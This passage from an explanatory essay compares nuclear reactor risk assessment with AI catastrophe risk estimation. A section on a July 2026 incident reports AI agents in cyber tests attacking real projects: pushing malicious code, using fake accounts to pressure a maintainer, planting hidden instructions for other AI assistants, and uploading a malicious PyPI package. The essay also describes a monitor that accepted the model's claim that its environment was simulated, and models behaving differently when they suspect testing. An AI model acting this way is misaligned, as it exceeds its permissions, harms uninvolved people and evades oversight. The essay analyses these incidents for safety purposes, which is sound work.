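SSHAC represents a profession's opinion, including its mistakes. If nearly all earthquake specialists share a false belief, a well-run study will report that belief with a narrow range. Someone also has to decide who counts as informed. This is easier for earthquakes, which have an established science and shared records, than for a subject whose specialists disagree about what expertise is.

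### Five answers and one number

To get a single number, analysts must combine the experts' estimates, and the rule they choose can matter more than the estimates themselves. Suppose five experts put a reactor's yearly chance of a core melt at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the estimates) is 10⁻⁴, while the arithmetic mean (their sum divided by five) is 2.2 × 10⁻³. For 100 reactors running for 30 years, the first implies 0.3 core melts and the second almost seven.

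The two rules also respond differently when one expert leaves or gives another answer:

| | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Without the highest answer | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Without the lowest answer | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Lowest answer changes to 10⁻¹² | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |

The most worried expert's answer accounts for 90% of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean treats high and low answers alike, but an expert who is extremely confident that nothing will go wrong can pull it far down. If one expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others answer.

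Brothers defended the geometric mean for the study of cooling-water losses, in which some experts gave answers several orders of magnitude above the rest. Brothers thought a combined figure should reflect the whole group, with some allowance for the minority. The panelists might also not be equally expert on every question, which weakens the case for giving them equal influence over a sum. The case for the arithmetic mean is partly that simple averages often perform as well as more complicated rules. The NRC used equal weights in NUREG-1150 for the same reason.

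The right rule depends mostly on why the experts disagree. Suppose all five are estimating the same thing with the same understanding, and each is off by some random factor. The errors then cancel in the geometric mean, which is a better guess than most of the individual answers. Suppose instead that the experts hold five rival theories, only one of which is true. If each theory is equally likely, the chance of a melt next year is the arithmetic mean, for the same reason that the mean of an uncertain frequency exceeds its median. The Livermore scientists disagreed about models, so their case looks more like the second.

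Sometimes no average is right. Brothers describes a forecasting example from the statisticians Clemen and Winkler, in which the chance of rain is 50% before anyone consults a forecaster. Two forecasters with independent evidence then each say 55%. Each has found a small reason to expect rain, and two small reasons together are stronger than one:

(0.55 / 0.45)² = 1.49

Those odds of rain correspond to a probability of about 60%, which is higher than either forecast. With ten such forecasters, the probability is nearly 90%. If all ten looked at the same satellite picture, the combined probability should stay at 55%. An analyst therefore needs to know where the experts got their information, and a questionnaire that collects only probabilities doesn't show this.

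A similar problem arises when experts give ranges. Suppose one expert's 90% range runs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and another's from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². Averaging the ends of the ranges on a scale of powers of ten gives 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. This is no wider on that scale than either original range, so the result no longer shows the disagreement. Averaging the two probability distributions instead keeps both views, and the combined 90% range runs from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻³. The NUREG-1150 project averaged distributions, so its result for the pump seals could keep the two peaks.

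There is also a case for not merging the experts' answers. Brothers notes that Morgan and Henrion recommended a sensitivity analysis when experts can't agree, which could use each expert's answer in turn. Morris objected to merging on more philosophical grounds: only individuals have beliefs, so a group's probability doesn't describe what anyone believes. Shafer replied that a single person can be as divided as a group.

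If the regulator's limit is 5 × 10⁻⁴, three of the five experts think the reactor passes and two think it fails. The geometric mean of their estimates is below the limit, but the arithmetic mean is above it. A report that gave only one of these figures would hide that the result depended on which mean the analyst chose. But the regulator still has to decide whether to license the reactor, and someone who receives five separate answers will combine them somehow, perhaps by listening to the expert they know best. It seems best to publish the individual answers and reasons first, and then any average, with the rule used to calculate it.

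### Surveys about AI catastrophe

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend even more on judgment. Jackson and colleagues note that specialists disagree about the structure of the scenarios and the values that go into them, and that most work on AI catastrophes handles this by describing several scenarios instead of assigning probabilities. Survey respondents do give probabilities, but usually for the whole catastrophe at once, an approach Rasmussen's team avoided for core melts.

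One of the largest surveys is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, roughly 15% of those they had invited. They put three versions of a question about extinction to different groups of respondents:

| The event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
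| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome as in the first version, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the median estimate for it was twice as high. Mentioning loss of control probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Different people estimated each one, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers, but a difference this large between random groups suggests that many respondents had no settled probability to report.

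The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. As a result, "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" and "AI researchers put the risk at 16%" are both fair summaries of the same answers. The low response rate could also skew the results, since researchers who worry about extinction may be more willing to fill in a survey about it, or those who find the question silly may be less willing.

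These researchers know how to build AI systems, which is only part of what the question requires. They have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous system, or of how hard it is to kill everyone. Their answers also date from 2023, and AI systems have become far more capable since then.

### Debates that did not converge

If experts disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, discussion should bring them closer together. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament that tested this with 80 specialists on various catastrophic risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. The participants had four months for discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments.

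| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI specialists (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

Neither the superforecasters nor the AI specialists persuaded the other group much. The superforecasters' record is evidence of good judgment, but it comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years. Asking them about an AI catastrophe is like asking a racing handicapper about the chance of a reactor vessel rupture. The specialists know more about AI, but people who already fear a risk are more likely to choose to study it.

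To look for the source of the disagreement, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Participants estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse of population or world output lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the concerned group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

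The two groups were much closer on whether AI would lead to some very bad outcome over the next thousand years, so part of their dispute was about how soon it would happen. They also disagreed about how much evidence is needed to believe a claim about an extraordinary event, and more data about AI won't quickly resolve that disagreement.

An average of the two final medians would be hard to interpret. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, and the geometric mean is about 1.5%, but almost nobody in the experiment held a view matching either of these averages. The two separate figures and each side's reasons are more useful to a government that wants to know which precautions both groups would accept.

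In a SSHAC study of AI risk, the same skeptics and concerned participants would instead act as evaluators, and each would have to say how much weight an informed reader should give the other group's model. Their answers might still differ widely. But a skeptic who gave even 5% weight to a model that puts the risk at 20% could no longer hold the overall risk at 0.12%, because 5% of 20% is 1%.

### Personal estimates

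Individual researchers' estimates get more attention than surveys. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter. Hubinger also judged current models low-risk, so the estimate is about systems that don't exist yet.

The figure is for ten years, while the survey questions covered a century or had no end date. A 10% chance in ten years is about 1% a year, and if that rate stayed the same until 2100, the total would be above 50%. But the rate may change, because the danger could be concentrated in the years when developers first build systems more capable than people. Without a model of when the risk arises, a reader can't convert one kind of estimate into the other.

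Someone in Hubinger's position sees evidence that outsiders don't, which is a reason to take the estimate seriously. But it is still one person's view, and published personal estimates are a poor sample of what the field thinks because journalists are more likely to notice researchers with striking opinions. NUREG-1150's experts had to break their questions into parts and document their reasoning, so a reviewer could object to a particular step, which isn't possible when an expert gives only a percentage.

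### Simulated experts

Eliciting forecasts from experts is slow and expensive, so analysts have begun to ask language models instead. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) averaged the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions and found the average about as accurate as that of 925 human forecasters. Today's models are much stronger, but those questions were answered within months, so the forecasts could be checked quickly, much like bets on a horse race.

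For AI risk itself, the most direct measurement is still Murray and colleagues' ransomware comparison, in which human experts sometimes put the increase in total risk more than ten times as high as simulated experts did. The comparison measures only whether the model imitates the human experts. Nobody has compared either group's estimates with AI's actual effect on ransomware losses.

Using several simulated experts doesn't help as much as it appears to. When the errors of *n* experts have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

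*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Five people with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.3 independent ones. Five copies of one model, with different professional backgrounds written into their instructions, might have a correlation of 0.9, and they would be worth about 1.1. (Both correlations are invented.) The copies may also give similar answers because they share a mistake, and an analyst who reads their agreement as confidence will report a range that is much too narrow.

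The more basic objection is that using a language model to estimate AI risk is circular. The model learned about cyberattacks and AI risk from what people wrote, so when its estimates match those of human experts, it may only be repeating them. It is also estimating the effects of systems like itself. If it is wrong about what AI can do, that error will affect every estimate, and if a future model were trying to mislead its developer, the developer could hardly rely on its estimate of the danger.

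Human experts have the same problem in a milder form. They read each other's papers, and many work for the companies whose products they assess. But the NUREG-1150 project could recruit from industry, universities and government, and ask each expert where a belief came from. A language model can also give a reason when asked, but that reason may not be what led to its estimate.

Simulated experts are easier to defend for tasks whose output people can check. A model could look for accidents missing from a list, find contradictions between an expert's answers, or argue during the interview for a value outside the expert's range. If it suggests a route into a network that the panel had overlooked, a security engineer can test whether the route works without relying on the model's estimate of how likely it is.

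## Checking an estimate against events

Experts who disagree about the probability of an accident could in principle wait to see how often it happens, but for core melts the wait is longer than anyone's career. By about 1977, US commercial reactors had run for roughly 300 reactor-years without a melt, which was very little evidence of how likely one was.

If melts happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* reactor-years is e^(−λ*T*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

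e^(−300λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / 300 = 0.01

That is one melt in 100 reactor-years, 200 times the WASH-1400 figure. The clean record was also likely under many lower rates:

| True core-melt frequency per reactor-year | Chance of no melt in 300 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 98.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 86% |
| 1 in 200 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |

A fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for 600 years without a core melt, or 60,000 reactor-years, to bring the upper bound on the probability of a melt down to 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. A single melt, like the one in 1979, can provide evidence against a low estimate much sooner.

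### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. Backup pumps started but delivered no water, because a maintenance lapse had left valves in their pipes shut. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened as designed to lower it. The valve then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed.

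Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The remaining water began to boil. When steam made the main coolant pumps shake, the operators shut them down, and the fuel overheated and melted. The molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and the containment building held nearly all the radioactivity.

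Supporters of WASH-1400 could argue that it had anticipated much of the Three Mile Island accident. The study had ranked small leaks as a greater risk than large pipe breaks, and a stuck relief valve is a small leak. It had identified operators as a weakness and listed backup feedwater valves left shut after a test. It had also predicted that most core melts would kill nobody in the short term. Budnitz, one of the 1978 reviewers, recalled in Bartel's *WASH-1400* that opponents of nuclear power had expected every core melt to contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

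Critics could reply that the accident wasn't in the study. As Bartel notes, the analysis of Surry had no sequence in which operators misread a meter and turn off pumps they need. Rasmussen's team had mostly considered operators who forget to do something, but these operators chose the wrong action. Defenders answered that Three Mile Island had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor with different steam generators from Surry's, so nobody should expect the sequences to match. That is fair, but the team had applied its results to 100 reactors, including some of that design.

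The timing was also evidence against the study's estimate. US reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years, and at the WASH-1400 rate the chance of a melt in that time was only 2%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance was 33%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should have been about 94% sure of the higher one after the melt. Someone who had favored the study's rate by 100 to 1 would still have favored it, but by only about 6 to 1.

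Both sides could reasonably claim that the accident supported them. It was consistent with the study's ranking of causes and its view of the consequences, but it also showed that the study's list of accident sequences was incomplete and was moderate evidence that its estimate of accident frequency was too low.

A very similar event had already happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators also cut off the emergency pumps. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. A record that counted only core melts would have omitted this event.

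### A factor of four, or nine

In 1981 Gerald Lellouche of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) tried to show that operating experience already limited how wrong the WASH-1400 study could be. His article, also titled *WASH-1400*, used three sets of records: US commercial water-cooled reactors, water-cooled reactors worldwide, and the worldwide group plus the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that the study's median could be too low by no more than a factor of four.

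Lellouche compared the 95% bound from the record with the study's upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the 50% value from the record with the study's median. After about 2,500 reactor-years without a melt, the 95% bound from the record is four times the study's upper bound. But it would take 15,000 reactor-years without a melt to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most four times the study's *median*, and none of the three sets was anywhere near that long.

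One of Parry's two objections in *Comments on "WASH-1400"* (1981) was that the spread in WASH-1400 partly represents real differences between plants, whereas Lellouche assumed that every plant has the same core-melt frequency. For example, if 3,000 reactor-years pass without a melt, the fleet's average rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. But a tenth of the plants could still have a rate of 1 in 100 if the rest were almost perfectly safe.

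Parry also objected to projecting the record of no core melts forward to the year 2000. Such a projection shows that the assumption of no melts is consistent with the WASH-1400 estimate, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is right, because it includes years that hadn't happened yet.

Lellouche conceded that the plants were probably not identical, but defended the assumption as the simplest one when there were no melts to analyze. He suggested that differences between components might average out across a whole plant. He also said he had never called WASH-1400 accurate, only conservative. In a note dated the same day as this reply, he reported that the factor of four didn't hold at the 95% level after all. The margin at that level rose to about nine under special statistical assumptions.

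EPRI had made a bolder claim in a report comparing its own review with that of Lewis and colleagues. The report's most likely result was that the WASH-1400 mean was 12 times too high and the error bars were 13 times too narrow. The error-bar result is hard to reconcile with EPRI's objection to the phrase "greatly understated".

Two years after the Three Mile Island accident, Parry and Lellouche both wrote as if no water-cooled reactor had yet suffered a core melt, and their statistical argument was about what that record of zero meant. There had in fact been one melt, at Three Mile Island, but nobody had yet seen inside the reactor. A camera first reached the core in 1982, and investigators later established that about half of it had melted.

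### Counting core melts since then

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the WASH-1400 frequency implies about one core melt. The observed number depends on how accidents are counted. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core-damaging accidents through 2021, treating Fukushima as one. Some count only the three most serious accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Others, such as the campaign group WISE International, count each of Fukushima's three melted cores.

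| What counts | Number | Observed frequency per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at the WASH-1400 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three most serious accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| All accidents with core damage | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 9 million |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 12 | 1 in 1,700 | about 1 in a billion |

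WASH-1400 therefore looks either a little optimistic or plainly wrong, depending on the row.

Fukushima can reasonably be counted as three core melts or as one accident. A core-melt frequency is the number of melted cores per reactor-year, so three cores should count as three. But one tsunami caused all three melts, and the last column assumes that accidents are independent. Three melts from one tsunami are much weaker evidence about reactors in general than three melts in three countries would be. Someone who wants to know how often a disaster will happen should count Fukushima once.

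Pooling different designs is a larger problem. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite and had no Western-style containment building. Counts of core damage usually include early gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, which partly melted in 1966. WASH-1400 was about water-cooled reactors in the United States, which have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. The study's estimate implies 0.25 expected melts over that period and a 22% chance of at least one. That record is consistent with the study's estimate, but also with a rate several times higher.

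The study's upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ has held up better than its central figure. The bound implies six melts in 20,000 reactor-years, more than the three or five in the upper rows of the table.

Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years worldwide and warned that more than one could happen within a decade. They used accident lists compiled by the Guardian newspaper and the researcher Benjamin Sovacool because the International Atomic Energy Agency had no public list. They found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents, depending on the list.

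Ten years have since passed without another core melt. With about 440 reactors, the higher rate implied 1.2 melts in that time and a 30% chance of none, while the WASH-1400 rate implied an 80% chance of none. These 4,400 reactor-years without a melt therefore favor the WASH-1400 rate by less than three to one, which is too little to resolve the dispute.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses are much more common than core melts. In 1979, following a recommendation by Lewis and colleagues, the NRC set up a program to study near misses, which it calls precursors. These are events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. The program calculates how close each one came to core damage.

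NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two measures. For an event such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the core would have been damaged given what actually failed. For a lasting weakness, such as a broken backup pump, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it was present. In both cases they set the failed equipment to "failed" in the plant's existing risk model and let everything else work or fail with its usual probability.

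Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power while one of its two backup generators is out of service. The other generator fails once in 50 attempts, and outside power is not restored in time in one case out of five. The conditional probability of an accident is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, even though the generator started this time and nobody outside the plant noticed.

Adding up each event's probability of leading to core damage, then dividing by the reactor-years observed, gives an estimate of core-damage frequency even if no core damage has occurred. Suppose a hypothetical record of 1,000 reactor-years contains ten events that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage and one that had a 1 in 100 chance. The probabilities add up to 0.011, which gives a rate of about one core-damage accident in 90,000 reactor-years. A single event accounts for 91% of that sum, so the estimate is less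 precise than a record of eleven events might suggest.

The program's first report covered 1969 to 1979, a period that included Three Mile Island and the fire at Browns Ferry. It estimated about 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the WASH-1400 figure. One of the most serious precursors since then was discovered at Davis-Besse in 2002, where acid had corroded a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel and left only a thin inner lining. The NRC calculated that this had raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000.

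Most reports turn out to be minor. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), US plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts set aside 141 after an initial screening and studied the other 24. The NRC keeps a public database of every precursor since the program began.

Checking an estimate against precursors is partly circular, because the probabilities for the safeguards that didn't fail come from the same kind of model that the precursors are supposed to test. An analyst who wrongly treats two generators as independent will also underestimate how close a plant came to an accident when one of them failed. Precursors are a good test of how often trouble starts and whether the model includes the sequences that really occur. For example, the 1977 Davis-Besse event would have shown that operators sometimes turn off pumps they need.

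### Testing parts of an AI risk model

The zero-event bound is useless for an AI catastrophe because the record is too short. Four years without a catastrophe give a 95% upper bound on the rate of three catastrophes every four years. The components of the risk models are easier to test.

The baseline in SaferAI's cyber models is one of these components. An analyst could backtest the ransomware model by building it from data up to 2021, using it to predict attacks and losses in 2022, and comparing the prediction with what happened. This is fairly easy for a world without much AI, provided the analyst ignores everything learned after the cutoff date.

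AI's contribution is harder to backtest because nobody observes the same year without AI. If a model predicts that AI will raise ransomware losses by 30%, but losses normally vary by about 20% from year to year because of police raids, insurance rules and luck, then neither a 30% rise nor an unchanged total would do much to confirm or refute the prediction.

Comparing several kinds of crime removes some of this noise. SaferAI's models predicted a large increase for amateur email fraud but a decrease for ransomware attacks on large firms. If both kinds of crime rise by the same amount, something other than AI is probably responsible, or the models' ranking is wrong. The comparison would require knowing whether the attackers used AI, which most incident records currently omit.

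Uplift trials, which compare people's success at a task with and without an AI system, can test individual steps. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% with reasonable reliability takes about 200 people in each group, which is expensive if they all need laboratory training. A trial is most useful for checking expert estimates if the experts write down their predictions before it starts. If the results fall outside most of their 90% ranges, analysts have reason to distrust those experts' ranges for steps that no trial can cover.

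Checking a model's predictions against ordinary events such as fraud would not validate the whole model, since an analyst could still combine accurate probabilities wrongly or leave out the most dangerous route to catastrophe. But if the model predicts ordinary fraud badly, we shouldn't put much trust in its estimates for catastrophes.

### A possible precursor in July 2026

AI developers and governments have no equivalent of the NRC's precursor program, although they have begun to see events that might belong in one. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills by asking them to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. There were 19 such actions,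 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to Muncaster, nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet, no monitor was watching the runs live, and the tasks were close to impossible, which may have encouraged the agents to look for other ways to complete them.

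These conditions don't disqualify the incident as a precursor. A nuclear analyst wouldn't ignore a loss of power because a generator happened to be out for maintenance, but would set that generator to "failed" and calculate what remained. The same approach here requires a definite bad outcome, such as malicious code spreading through widely used software, and a list of the barriers that still stood. With invented numbers:

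- The maintainer accepts the code: 0.05
- Nobody finds it before release: 0.2
- It spreads to enough important systems to cause a disaster: 0.01

The product is 1 in 10,000. Nobody has evidence for numbers like these, and they are probably not independent, since code good enough to fool the maintainer is more likely to fool everyone else.

An earlier incident went further. Anthropic describes a test in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The developer had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In the example above, the first two barriers would already have failed, leaving a probability of 1 in 100. A precursor program exists to compare incidents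 in this way, although this one was not necessarily a hundred times more dangerous.

AI investigators, unlike reactor analysts, can also replay an incident with one circumstance changed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 used to continue its task. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, although when asked separately, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

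Replays can show that a good outcome was lucky. In another incident that Anthropic studied, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. An incident log would have recorded that the model behaved well in the end, but in most replays it continued the attack, which indicates that a worse outcome was more likely.

The simulations have a weakness that reactor models don't, because an AI may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it too often recognized that it was in a simulation. Opus 5.5 showed improved behavior, but perhaps partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested.

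### What a precursor program would need

A program would first need to find the incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the PyPI incident because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the argument that the environment was simulated. That would have been a common-cause failure, since the same bad reasoning would have caused both the attack and the failure to detect it. The company's live blocking monitors did catch the behavior when the company tested them.

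Analysts would also need to know how many runs could have gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine unauthorized runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or about one in five. The first three incidents in the company's own records involved six runs out of 141,000, or one in 23,500. These rates aren't comparable, because UK AISI gave every run internet access, while most of the company's runs probably had none. The reactor-year is a crude unit, but everyone uses it. AI developers would have to agree on a similar unit, such as hours of agent activity with internet access, and record which safeguards were on.

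Finally, someone other than the developer should do the calculation. The NRC analyzes precursors itself instead of leaving that to plant owners. Anthropic has given METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. This is a useful start, but it depends on an agreement with one company. Jackson and colleagues argue that AI risk modeling needs institutions that can maintain and update the models. A program that collected precursors from every major developer would give those institutions data for the updates.

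### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

An AI risk estimate goes out of date much sooner than an estimate for a nuclear reactor. Surry Unit 1 has run since 1972, and its early operating records still describe much the same machine.

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes successfully 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. WASH-1400 took three years. At this pace, time horizons would grow about 1,000-fold during an AI study of the same length. Even by the end of a nine-month uplift trial, the system tested would have less than a fifth of the latest models' time horizon.

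Estimates of the pace also change. In January 2026, METR (2026) shortened its estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

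In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold increase in time horizon therefore isn't a fixed step in ability, and an analyst can't assume that it multiplies last year's risk estimate by ten. It is safer to conclude that last year's estimate describes systems that attackers and companies have largely stopped using.

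Making forecasts in advance might help, but AI forecasts are hard to score even when the date arrives. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (with a range from 5 to 66), and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to the original forecast. But they had switched to new, harder tasks because the best models had nearly exhausted the old ones, so the two figures aren't on the same scale.

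The short life of each model also limits what a clean record can prove. Reactor analysts can add this year's operation to last year's, which lowers the upper bound. But if a developer replaces its model every few months, the old model's harmless record counts toward the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. Parry questioned the same assumption for reactors, and it is harder to defend when the new model can do things the old one couldn't.

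## Presentation, independent review and the loss of official support

When too few accidents have happened to test an estimate, readers have to trust the people who made and checked it. In October 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published WASH-1400 with high praise. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. In the same statement, it supported wider use of the study's method. These positions are consistent because the Commission had advertised the total risk, while the reviewers it later appointed valued the method and its ranking of causes.

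### Reactors, cars and meteors

The complete study was nearly a foot thick. Most of the public and most policymakers read only the executive summary, which ran to 12 pages. In it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared the risk from 100 reactors with familiar ways to die:

| Cause | Chance of death per person per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
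| Hurricanes | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

Accompanying graphs put the chance of a reactor accident with 1,000 or more deaths at one in a million per year, the same as the chance that a meteor would kill that many people in a US city. According to Bartel's *WASH-1400*, Atomic Energy Commission chair Dixy Lee Ray had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice.

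These comparisons mix different kinds of evidence. The figure for motor vehicles comes from 55,791 deaths that officials counted in a single year, and anyone can work out the odds of a poker hand because the whole deck is known. The reactor figure came from a calculation about accidents that had never happened. The table doesn't show this difference. The notes under the graphs even gave the calculated reactor probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five either way, which was narrower than the margin for the largest disasters on record, whose probabilities might be 20 times too high.

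The summary also included graphs of "fatalities" that counted only people who would die soon after the accident. According to a footnote, this made the comparison consistent, since nobody had figures for the long-term effects of fires or plane crashes. That is a reasonable argument, but the rule excludes most deaths from a reactor accident, which would be cancers that appear over decades, while excluding almost none from plane crashes.

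A table on page 10 of the summary shows how much this matters. The team expected an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year to cause 170 extra cancer deaths a year, or about 5,000 if that rate lasted for 30 years. At the same probability, the graph of "fatalities" shows fewer than ten. The 170 deaths would be real even though, as the team correctly pointed out, they would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancer deaths that normally occur each year in an exposed population of 10 million.

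The figure of 1 in 5 billion has the same problem. It applies to the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor and implies about 0.003 deaths a year among them. Another table in the summary gives two deaths a year for the same people and the same 100 reactors. That is a chance of 1 in 7.5 million, nearly 700 times higher. The summary doesn't explain the difference, but the second figure probably includes later cancers.

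Page 11 described the land contamination that the worst accident could cause. People might have to leave 290 square miles, and inspectors would have to check milk and other produce for a month or two over an area about 50 times larger. Property damage could reach $14 billion.

The team wrote that it had not judged whether the risk was acceptable, but its choice of comparisons encouraged readers to do so. The Commission's press release went further. According to a later account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the release called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" and repeated the figure of 1 in 5 billion.

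### Eighteen hundred pages of comments

Rasmussen's team had asked for criticism of its 1974 draft before publishing the final version. About 90 organizations and individuals sent some 1,800 pages of comments. The team answered them in an appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975).

Some comments led to large corrections. The draft contained an error about how quickly weather removes radioactive cesium from the ground. Mainly because the team corrected this, the average number of later cancers rose about sevenfold in the final version. The area needing decontamination grew fivefold, and the area people would have to leave grew tenfold. The team also added large electrical fires, such as the one at Browns Ferry, to the analysis and tripled the probability of one type of shutdown failure. But the core-melt frequency fell slightly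 after the team corrected some other errors.

The team maintained that none of this changed its basic conclusion. It also wrote that all but one of the predicted consequences had stayed within a factor of three of the draft, but then listed four exceptions. The conclusion could survive a tenfold correction because the claimed margin was a factor of 1,000 or more. But an error that large in a draft is a reason to wonder what else readers had missed.

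The team decided that most of the comments needed no response. In some, readers asked for information already in the draft, which they had apparently missed. In others, they misread the study, raised matters beyond its scope, or disagreed without offering facts or analysis.

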